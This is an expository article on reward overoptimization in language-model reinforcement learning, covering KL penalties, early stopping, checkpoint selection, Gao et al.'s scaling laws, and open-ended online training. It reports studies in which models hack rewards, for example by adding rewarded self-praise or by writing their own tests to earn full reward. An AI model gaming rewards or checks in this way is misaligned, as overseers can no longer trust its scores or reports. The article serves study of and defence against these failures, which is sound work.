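# Early stopping, KL penalties and checkpoint selection in unbounded online reinforcement learning

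## From a bounded training run to open-ended online learning

Early stopping, KL penalties and checkpoint selection are limits that developers place on the reinforcement learning of language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, a program scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so training that goes on long enough tends to produce responses that score well but aren't good. The limits exist to prevent this. They developed alongside training runs that end before the model is released. A few products now train on their users' reactions with no end date, which raises the question of how much each limit depended on training having an end.

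Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The run optimizes a *proxy reward*, which may be a learned model of human judgement, a rule such as whether a program passes its tests, or a measured reaction from users. The *gold reward* is the one the developers care about. Nobody can compute it in ordinary training, so experimenters use a stand-in. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They had it label pairs of responses and trained other, mostly much smaller proxy models on those labels, so that they could track both rewards through a run.

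*Overoptimization* is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized model has actually improved at the proxy, but the proxy doesn't quite measure the right thing. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted to encourage. One of Lambert's examples is a model that repeats rare tokens (words or fragments of words) because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

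### One classical run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought these limits into wide use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training run behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, in enough detail to walk through it.

The researchers began with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text from the internet. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The fine-tuned model was both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the *reference policy*, the fixed model from which the researchers measured how far the policy had moved.

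Next came the comparisons. For each of roughly 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. On these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a network that assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference in reward is therefore a prediction about a human choice. If one response leads another by 1, the reward model predicts that a labeler will prefer it about 73% of the time.

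Ouyang and colleagues tested this proxy by splitting their labelers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on and 70% of the choices of the group left out. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so on ordinary responses the reward model was nearly as accurate as human disagreement allows. The test covers the kind of response the labelers had been ranking, so it doesn't measure how well the reward model scores the stranger responses that a long optimization may produce.

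The third stage optimized the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that makes well-rewarded responses more probable while limiting the size of each update. In every round the current policy answered 512 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO updated the policy's weights. Every model trained for 500 rounds, or 256,000 scored answers. There were about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each came up about eight times. *Early stopping* means ending training before the gold reward begins to fall, either on a signal that the fall is near or at a preset limit such as the 500 rounds here, if that limit comes soon enough.

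Developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's weights at different points in training. In *checkpoint selection*, they use tests and human review to choose which one to release. Ouyang and colleagues chose among their supervised models by the reward model's score on held-out prompts, because they found that it predicted human preference better than validation loss did. This method takes little effort, but any errors in the reward model affect the choice. They evaluated the models trained with reinforcement learning mainly by having people compare responses to prompts from customers who were absent from the training data. These people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

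A *bounded run* is a training run with a planned end, after which the developers freeze the weights and review the model before release.

Such runs are also called "offline", but writers use the word differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which reports an earlier OpenAI experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, calls its setting offline because the researchers alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining on everything collected so far. Their optimizer still drew fresh summaries from the current policy, which other writers would call online. Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, for example, applies "offline" to supervised training on a fixed dataset and "online" to reinforcement learning on samples the model has just produced. Timing matters more than sampling for the three limits, so a run counts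 as offline here if its reward data and training are complete before release, whatever the optimizer samples from.

### Measuring and pricing distance

The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. For a prompt x it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

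where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy and the sum runs over all possible responses. In words: take the responses the policy now gives, ask how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the reference policy gives each half the time. After training, the policy gives the first 90% of the time. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gave the first response, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It would be one nat if the policy always gave a response that the reference gives 37% of the time. At ten nats, the policy could always be giving a response that the reference gives about once in 22,000 attempts.

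A *KL penalty* subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. The policy then maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average, over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and the coefficient β sets the price of a nat. In practice the training program charges each response β times the logarithm of its probability ratio, and the average of those charges is the divergence.

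Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that price a drift of ten nats costs 0.2 units of reward, and a lead of 0.2 corresponds to a predicted win in 55% of comparisons. So a fairly slight advantage, as the reward model sees it, pays for quite a long journey. (The version released under the InstructGPT name also had a third term in its objective, which rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text well, because reinforcement learning alone had worsened its results on some standard language tests.)

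Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing to a single style of response and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are meaningful. The alternative is a *KL budget*, a hard cap on the divergence that applies however large the reward. A penalty allows more divergence if the reward is large enough, so how tightly a given penalty coefficient limits the policy depends on how much reward is available.

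### Steps, distance and releases

Steps, distance and releases can each have a bound. These bounds are easy to confuse because, in a bounded run, all three quantities stop growing at the same time.

Early stopping relies on the number of optimization steps, and it assumes that someone can choose the last step in advance or at least recognize it when training gets there. KL penalties and KL budgets restrict how far the policy moves from the reference policy, and the formula for the divergence doesn't include time. Checkpoint selection depends on how many releases people have to review. It assumes a manageable number of candidates and enough time to test them before users interact with the model.

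The bounds influence one another. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model rose throughout reinforcement learning, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. For a given set of training settings, limiting the steps therefore also limited the distance. But the link is loose, because a run with a high learning rate can move far in few steps, and a run with a strict KL limit can continue for a million steps and stay close to the reference model. Neither the number of steps nor the KL distance determines how many versions are released. A company could release one model at the end of a very long run, or a thousand models in a year that all lie within a few nats of the same reference.

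### A run with no planned end

An *open-ended run*, also known as unbounded online reinforcement learning, is training that continues on feedback from deployment with no planned end. The developer serves the current policy to users, records what they do, converts the record into reward and updates the weights. The developer then serves the updated policy, and its users supply the next round of reward. Lambert lists some user reactions that could be converted into reward, such as asking for another response, closing the tab or writing an angry message. These reactions are also proxies, since a person who closes the tab may have given up or may have got what they came for.

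The data change along with the source of reward. InstructGPT used a fixed set of 31,000 prompts, whereas a deployed system gets whatever requests people bring that week, and those requests change as people learn what it can do. Continual learning is the wider field that studies training on a sequence of new data. Wolfe describes a range of setups, from training thoroughly on each large batch before the next arrives to making a brief update for every new item. An open-ended run can fall anywhere in that range. Much of the field's work concerns catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model acquires new ones. This is a separate hazard from overoptimization, since a model can forget how to translate French without exploiting any reward.

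An open-ended run has no final model. Each checkpoint that serves users is temporary, so a careful human evaluation like OpenAI's in 2022 describes only the version the labelers saw.

A training run can learn from users and still be bounded. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, but its rewards came from a model of hired labelers' judgements, and the run ended. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that the last two stages can be repeated by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy. Repeating these stages in rounds is called *iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each round stops, and someone can inspect the result before the next begins. The developers then have to choose the reference policy from which the KL penalty measures distance.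 If they replace the old reference with the current policy, called a *reference reset*, the penalty starts again from zero. A long enough series of rounds with resets starts to resemble an open-ended run with pauses.

### How common open-ended training is at the end of 2026

Most frontier models, meaning the most capable systems of the large laboratories, still come out of bounded runs. The evidence for this is consistent but largely indirect, since laboratories seldom publish their training schedules. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight flagship releases from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI in ten days of November, each with its own date and model identifier. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, has a knowledge cutoff in June and a guarantee against retirement for a year. In December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026),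 a report in the Chinese technology press, Anthropic published measurements of three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish added that most of the year's Claude models had each taken less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A total for a single training run implies that the run finished. These details concern a model's initial training more than its reinforcement learning, so they support the claim but don't prove it.

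Anthropic handles faults in a way that suits a model whose weights stay fixed after release. When its tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June found worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic responded largely by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation on its website, and left the fix in training to future releases. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations again for Mythos 5.1, with mixed results compared with the earlier model.

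Descriptions of the field agree that models learn in separate runs before deployment. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that RLHF happens in large chunks before deployment, and that praising a model in a chat doesn't change its weights. The same article quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, but Anthropic's releases that year still look like the products of separate runs. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik complained in a March 2026 paper that all the learning takes place before deployment, under human management, and then stops, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. There is a commercial reason to keep weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that users trust a system with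 static weights because what worked yesterday should work today.

The evidence that some products do update continually is narrower. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the code editor Cursor uses its users' responses as a reward signal to train its coding model, and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, after automated tests. Cursor had previously used the technique on Tab, another of its models. Both models come from one company, and the evidence is that company's own account. This is enough to show that open-ended training is used outside the laboratory, but not how widely.

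## How true reward rises and then falls as optimization continues

Researchers had often seen overoptimization but hadn't measured it carefully, because tracking it with human labelers costs too much. Gao and colleagues could measure it because their gold reward came from a model instead of human labelers. Later work still starts from their curves and the formulas they fitted to them.

The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies but dropped them, since they did little better than chance. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, and in one comparison a 6-billion-parameter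 policy. They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. In almost every run they left out the KL penalty, having found that it affected the gold reward much as early stopping does.

They optimized the proxy reward both by reinforcement learning with PPO, as in InstructGPT, and by *best-of-n sampling*. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the program returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights. A larger n means more optimization. The KL divergence between the returned responses and the policy's ordinary ones is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for a thousand samples and 10 nats for 60,000.

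One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of a hundred, it scored a description of a tornado highest, far above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored the tornado far below the sponge (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model scored that slightly above the sponge. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The pothole is also a reminder that the gold model is a stand-in for human judgment and has its own biases.

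### The two laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling they found

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward climbs and β how strongly the climb bends over. (This β has nothing to do with the coefficient of a KL penalty, for which the literature uses the same letter.)

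Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning law by comparing how well several forms fitted and extrapolated. This law has a known defect at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. The alternatives they tried without this defect either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. The law therefore describes only the middle and later parts of a run.

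The constants for one method don't apply to the other. Gold reward peaked and declined at much larger KL divergences under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A distance of 20 nats is therefore a poor measure of how hard someone has optimized unless one also knows the method.

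### Where the reward peaks and where the gain runs out

Under the best-of-n law, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d. Setting it to zero gives the distance at the peak:

$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

The gold reward there is β times d_peak. The whole gain has gone when α − β ln d = 0, which happens at

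$$d_{\text{zero}}=e^{\alpha/\beta}=e\cdot d_{\text{peak}}$$

True reward falls back to its starting value when the policy's distance d from the initial policy is e, or about 2.7, times the distance at which reward peaked. KL divergence is the square of d, so it is then e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

As an illustration, if α/β is 2.5 (not a value Gao and colleagues report), the gain peaks at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, where the KL divergence is about 20 nats. The gain falls to zero at d = e^2.5, or about 12.2, where the KL divergence is about 148 nats.

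The curve has the same shape around its peak for every proxy. At t times the peak distance, the gain is t(1 − ln t) times the peak gain, regardless of the two constants.

| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% |
| 3 | 9 | −30% |

Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and the first column can be read as the length of the run. A policy that peaks at step 1,000 would still have 89% of its gain at step 1,500 and none of it by about step 2,700. These figures hold only if the fitted law extrapolates that far and d keeps growing at the same pace, and neither is certain. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping slightly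 before or after the peak loses little. An unbounded run eventually passes every row of the table unless something stops d from growing or changes the proxy.

### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy reward model, the gold reward peaks at a larger KL distance. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so a small change in β moves the peak a lot. In the illustration above, lowering β by 20% moves the peak from 20 nats to about 70 and raises the gold reward there by about half.

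With the proxy's size held at 12 million parameters, training it on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, whatever their size. Training a proxy four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold reward, but training it on four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the peak gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

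Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. This is surprising because one might expect a larger policy to find the proxy's weak points sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, although the larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from training. They saw this with both a small proxy and one of 3 billion parameters, but they tested only two policy sizes and list a fuller study as future work.

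### Why the gold reward turns down

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law covers several mechanisms, some of which can't make true reward fall. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of these mechanisms.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and both average zero. A response with a very high proxy reward is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky with the error. If X and Z follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward p is

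$$p\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

When the error varies as much as the gold reward does, responses with a proxy reward of 2 have an average gold reward of 1, and those with a proxy reward of 4 have an average gold reward of 2. This kind of regressional Goodhart makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues connect it with α. The further α falls below the slope of the proxy reward, the more optimization goes into selecting for noise.

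The argument depends on extreme errors being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that optimization can raise true utility without limit if the error is independent and light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare quickly. It also proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward from a few responses with enormous errors, while their true utility stays about where it began.

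*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization pushes the policy to produce outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on responses where longer answers were always better. It learns to reward length, and keeps doing so for answers far longer than any it has seen, where extra length no longer helps. They expect this to be the main reason true reward falls, and attribute the β term mostly to it. That would also explain why β shrinks in larger reward models, which presumably generalize better. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also mention causal Goodhart, in which length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so a policy that pads its answers gains proxy reward without improving quality. In their experiments, this would look the same as regressional Goodhart.

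In *adversarial Goodhart*, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak for this, so their data contain no examples of it. They advise caution about extrapolating the laws, which may break down once models are capable enough, possibly with abrupt changes instead of smooth trends. The 2.7-fold margin between the peak and zero therefore applies to policies that find a proxy's errors by chance during training, and developers can't assume it for a policy that looks for them.

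### Overoptimization without a reward model

Training methods that dispense with the reward model may still have a reward that can be exploited. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses that people have already compared. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy, so the policy's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward.

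Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimization in DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven settings for how closely the policy is held to the reference. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human one in the dataset.

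Looser settings helped at first and then hurt. With the loosest ones, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse while moving steadily further from the reference policy. This happened within the first pass through the dataset, so repeated examples can't explain the decline. The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore better evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than they are for the exact formula.

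The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant and showed little or no decline with IPO. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, because a larger model trained with DPO is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models resisted overoptimization in their experiments too.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to an objective that very different policies can satisfy equally well. For example, if one person preferred response A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody compared C with anything, DPO's loss depends only on how the policy scores A relative to B, and it is lowest when the two score equally. A policy that splits its probability between A and B achieves this, but so does one that always answers C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many responses are in the same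 position as C. In a small artificial problem, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. The training statistics were also little help in detecting the problem in the summarization runs, because neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relation to the win rate among models of the same size.

### Later measurements

Most of this evidence relies on one model judging another, so experiments with a different kind of gold reward are especially informative. In a human evaluation reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), ordinary PPO had improved the policy by step 79, but the policy's quality had dropped severely by step 158, even though the proxy reward rose throughout. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested standard best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school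 mathematics problems with known answers, and found that the share of correct answers rises and then falls as n grows.

The pattern also appears with a newer kind of reward based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using as the reward the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as met. Every 20 steps, this training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both graded the policy's responses to prompts from a separate benchmark. On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about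 46% at step 600.

The stronger judge isn't ground truth either. Yang and colleagues reply that a constant bias would shift the judge's whole curve up or down, but couldn't make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. They concede that the curves could diverge this way if the judge's errors changed along with the policy.

True reward seems to fall partly because the optimization target is fixed. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step shrank the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. Retraining the reward model between rounds has a similar effect in the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), as Gao and colleagues' law would predict.

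True reward doesn't always fall when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of responses is correct, so best-of-n sampling with this proxy does no harm at any n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, true reward under best-of-n sampling and similar methods either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. Their abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable, but the theorem allows all four patterns.

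The best recent candidates for a plateau come from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for about 460 steps. At each step the current policy wrote pairs of stories, a judge model picked the better one, and the policy learned from that choice. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold Elo ratings, which are computed from pairwise wins. Policies trained with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning ended only 60 points below their peak on average, compared with 130 points for judges that wrote out their reasoning first. The six highest-rated configurations reached their peaks, between about 1,450 and 1,740, within the last 40 steps.

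Raychev and colleagues saw little of what follows those late peaks, so a longer run might have shown a clearer fall. The gold ratings are also open to doubt. In one of the settings where the bare-verdict judge did well, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge was itself a bare-verdict model from the same family as the proxies, so it may miss the same flaws, and quality may fall even where the gold curve is flat. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the peak stories from the two kinds of judge, the bare-verdict side won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to even.

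In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end. This looks like the faster exploitation by larger policies that Gao and colleagues expected but didn't find. But Gao and colleagues measured when reward peaked by KL divergence, and Raychev and colleagues by training step, so both results could be right if the larger policy moved further from its starting point with each step. Yang and colleagues' figures show no steady trend with size. On science questions, the drop from the peak to the average over steps 400 to 600 was about 16 points for their smallest policy, 22 for the middle one and 17 for the largest. The largest policy in any of these comparisons had 8 billion parameters, so they don't establish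 whether a frontier model would peak sooner.

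## Early stopping when the run has no end

If the fitted laws hold, a run that keeps optimizing a fixed proxy eventually loses whatever gold reward it gained. The simplest precaution is to stop before then. To do this well, a developer needs a signal of gold reward that training hasn't influenced and a peak that stays in place long enough for the signal to be useful, and must be willing to end the learning. These conditions are fairly easy to meet in a bounded run, because the developer can set aside test prompts, the tasks stay the same, and the project was going to end anyway.

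### Consulting the same test again and again

A held-out test is trustworthy because nothing in training depends on its results. This is no longer quite true once a developer discards a checkpoint because of its score. Statisticians study the consequences under the name *adaptive data analysis*, in which an analyst uses earlier results from a dataset to choose what to try on it next.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can predict, so every model's real accuracy is 50%. Someone submits 100 sets of random guesses and sees only the score of each set. The luckiest set will score about 54%. If the person instead flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote on each question, the result will score about 60% on this test and still 50% on new questions. With 1,000 sets, the luckiest scores about 55% and the vote about 79%. The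 overestimate from picking the best of k attempts grows roughly with √(ln k), while the overestimate from building on k earlier scores can grow with √k.

Stopping once resembles picking the luckiest set, but an open-ended run is closer to the vote because each check determines which weights the next updates build on. Cursor's fastest reported pace of one checkpoint every five hours would mean about 1,750 checks a year. The vote is a deliberate worst case, and ordinary training would exploit a test much less efficiently. No gradient passes through the test, so the pressure on it is much weaker than the pressure on the reward, but it still accumulates over repeated checks.

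Developers can write new test questions or reveal less about each score, for example by adding noise or reporting only large changes. New questions need new gold judgements for as long as the run continues, and noise hides small declines. Neither remedy helps if the test shares a bias with the proxy, such as favouring long answers.

### A peak that moves

Overoptimization doesn't begin at a fixed step, even for one model and one known flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a deliberately flawed reward. One judge graded each response against a rubric, and another added a bonus whenever the response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. This let them track the clean score separately from the rewarded one. They dated the onset of reward hacking to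 the step at which the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring responses had both passed set thresholds.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset on instruction following | Onset on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking seen | Step 68 |
| Praise of itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A set output format | Step 301 | No hacking seen |

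The model found the bonus for blessings within 68 steps on medical questions and never found it on instruction following. Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to how often the feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. If good answers already tend to contain it, training reinforces it along with them. Within each task, the features more closely associated with good answers took over sooner. There are only three such runs per task, but they suggest onset depends on what people ask for, which changes in a deployed system.

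Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded far more runs, 325 in total, in which models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems that they could also cheat on. In one setup, a model could write its own tests and earn full reward for passing them. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. Onset shifted with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. Hacking tended to start sooner when easy problems came first, perhaps because correct solutions to the hard problems left for later were too rare to compete with the hacks. A model that cheated more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset earlier.

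Chance also affected onset. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a training recipe to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, the prediction was off by 24% on average. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, was off by only 11% on recipes that weren't used to fit it. They used it to choose problem orders that delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. This is useful for bounded runs, but the simulator requires the problems and their order in advance, and in an open-ended run the users decide both.

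Neither experiment shows exactly when gold reward peaks, since hacking can become common somewhat before or after the peak. But they show that a step limit based on one run may be far too late or needlessly early for the next.

Suppose the developer finds the peak anyway and stops there. Stopping freezes the weights, so the system no longer learns from new requests, even though the developer chose live feedback so that it would. If the developer later restarts training from that checkpoint with the same proxy, the policy resumes at the same point on the curve.

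### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a geometric argument to derive a stopping rule that requires only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. The rule doesn't require a held-out test or an estimate of where the true reward peaks.

They consider an environment with a finite set of states and actions. For a language model, a state could be the text so far and an action the next token. A policy π then has an *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action a in each state s:

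$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with the discount factor γ giving later steps less weight. Its expected total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of this frequency times the reward there. If the frequencies are treated as coordinates, each policy is a point in space, and each reward function is a direction in which the total reward rises at a constant rate. The points that policies can reach form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random.

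Let R₀ be the true reward and R₁ the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues project both onto the space in which the solid lies, which discards the parts of a reward that no choice of policy can affect. They then measure the angle between the projections. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90°, moving a policy inside the solid straight in the proxy's direction also increases its true reward.

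Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't continue straight ahead. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, even if this lowers the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

The stopping rule follows from this picture. Suppose the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. If the policy's next move makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at a rate proportional to cos φ. Some possible true reward falls if φ and θ add up to more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ. Training should therefore stop at the first step where

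$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR_1\rVert$$

Here J is the expected total reward, and MR₁ is the projected proxy. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved. If θ is 30°, training stops once this rate falls below half of what it would be for a move straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 10°, training can continue until the rate falls to about 17% of that value.

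If the true angle is at most θ, the true reward never falls before the stop. If the rate of proxy gain also declines steadily along the path, no other stopping point on that path has a better worst case. An uneven decline can make the rule stop at a poor moment, but the true reward still doesn't fall before then. An underestimate of θ removes this guarantee, and the policy may then end up no better than it would have without the rule.

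Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They raised the optimization pressure by weakening a term that kept the policy random, so their "training" is a series of solved problems instead of gradient steps. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule has to stop as soon as any reward within the angle θ would fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. About four in five experiments had no fall to prevent, so much of that loss was unnecessary. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

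The guarantee holds only for a fixed environment, and if the environment changes, it needs a new limit on the angle. Suppose a support assistant earns reward when a customer doesn't complain, while the company wants the problem solved. If every customer with an unsolved problem complains, the proxy and the true reward rank policies identically and the angle is zero. If the next customers give up without complaining, the angle can become large even though nobody has changed the reward. Users are part of the environment in an open-ended run, so a limit measured last month may be wrong today.

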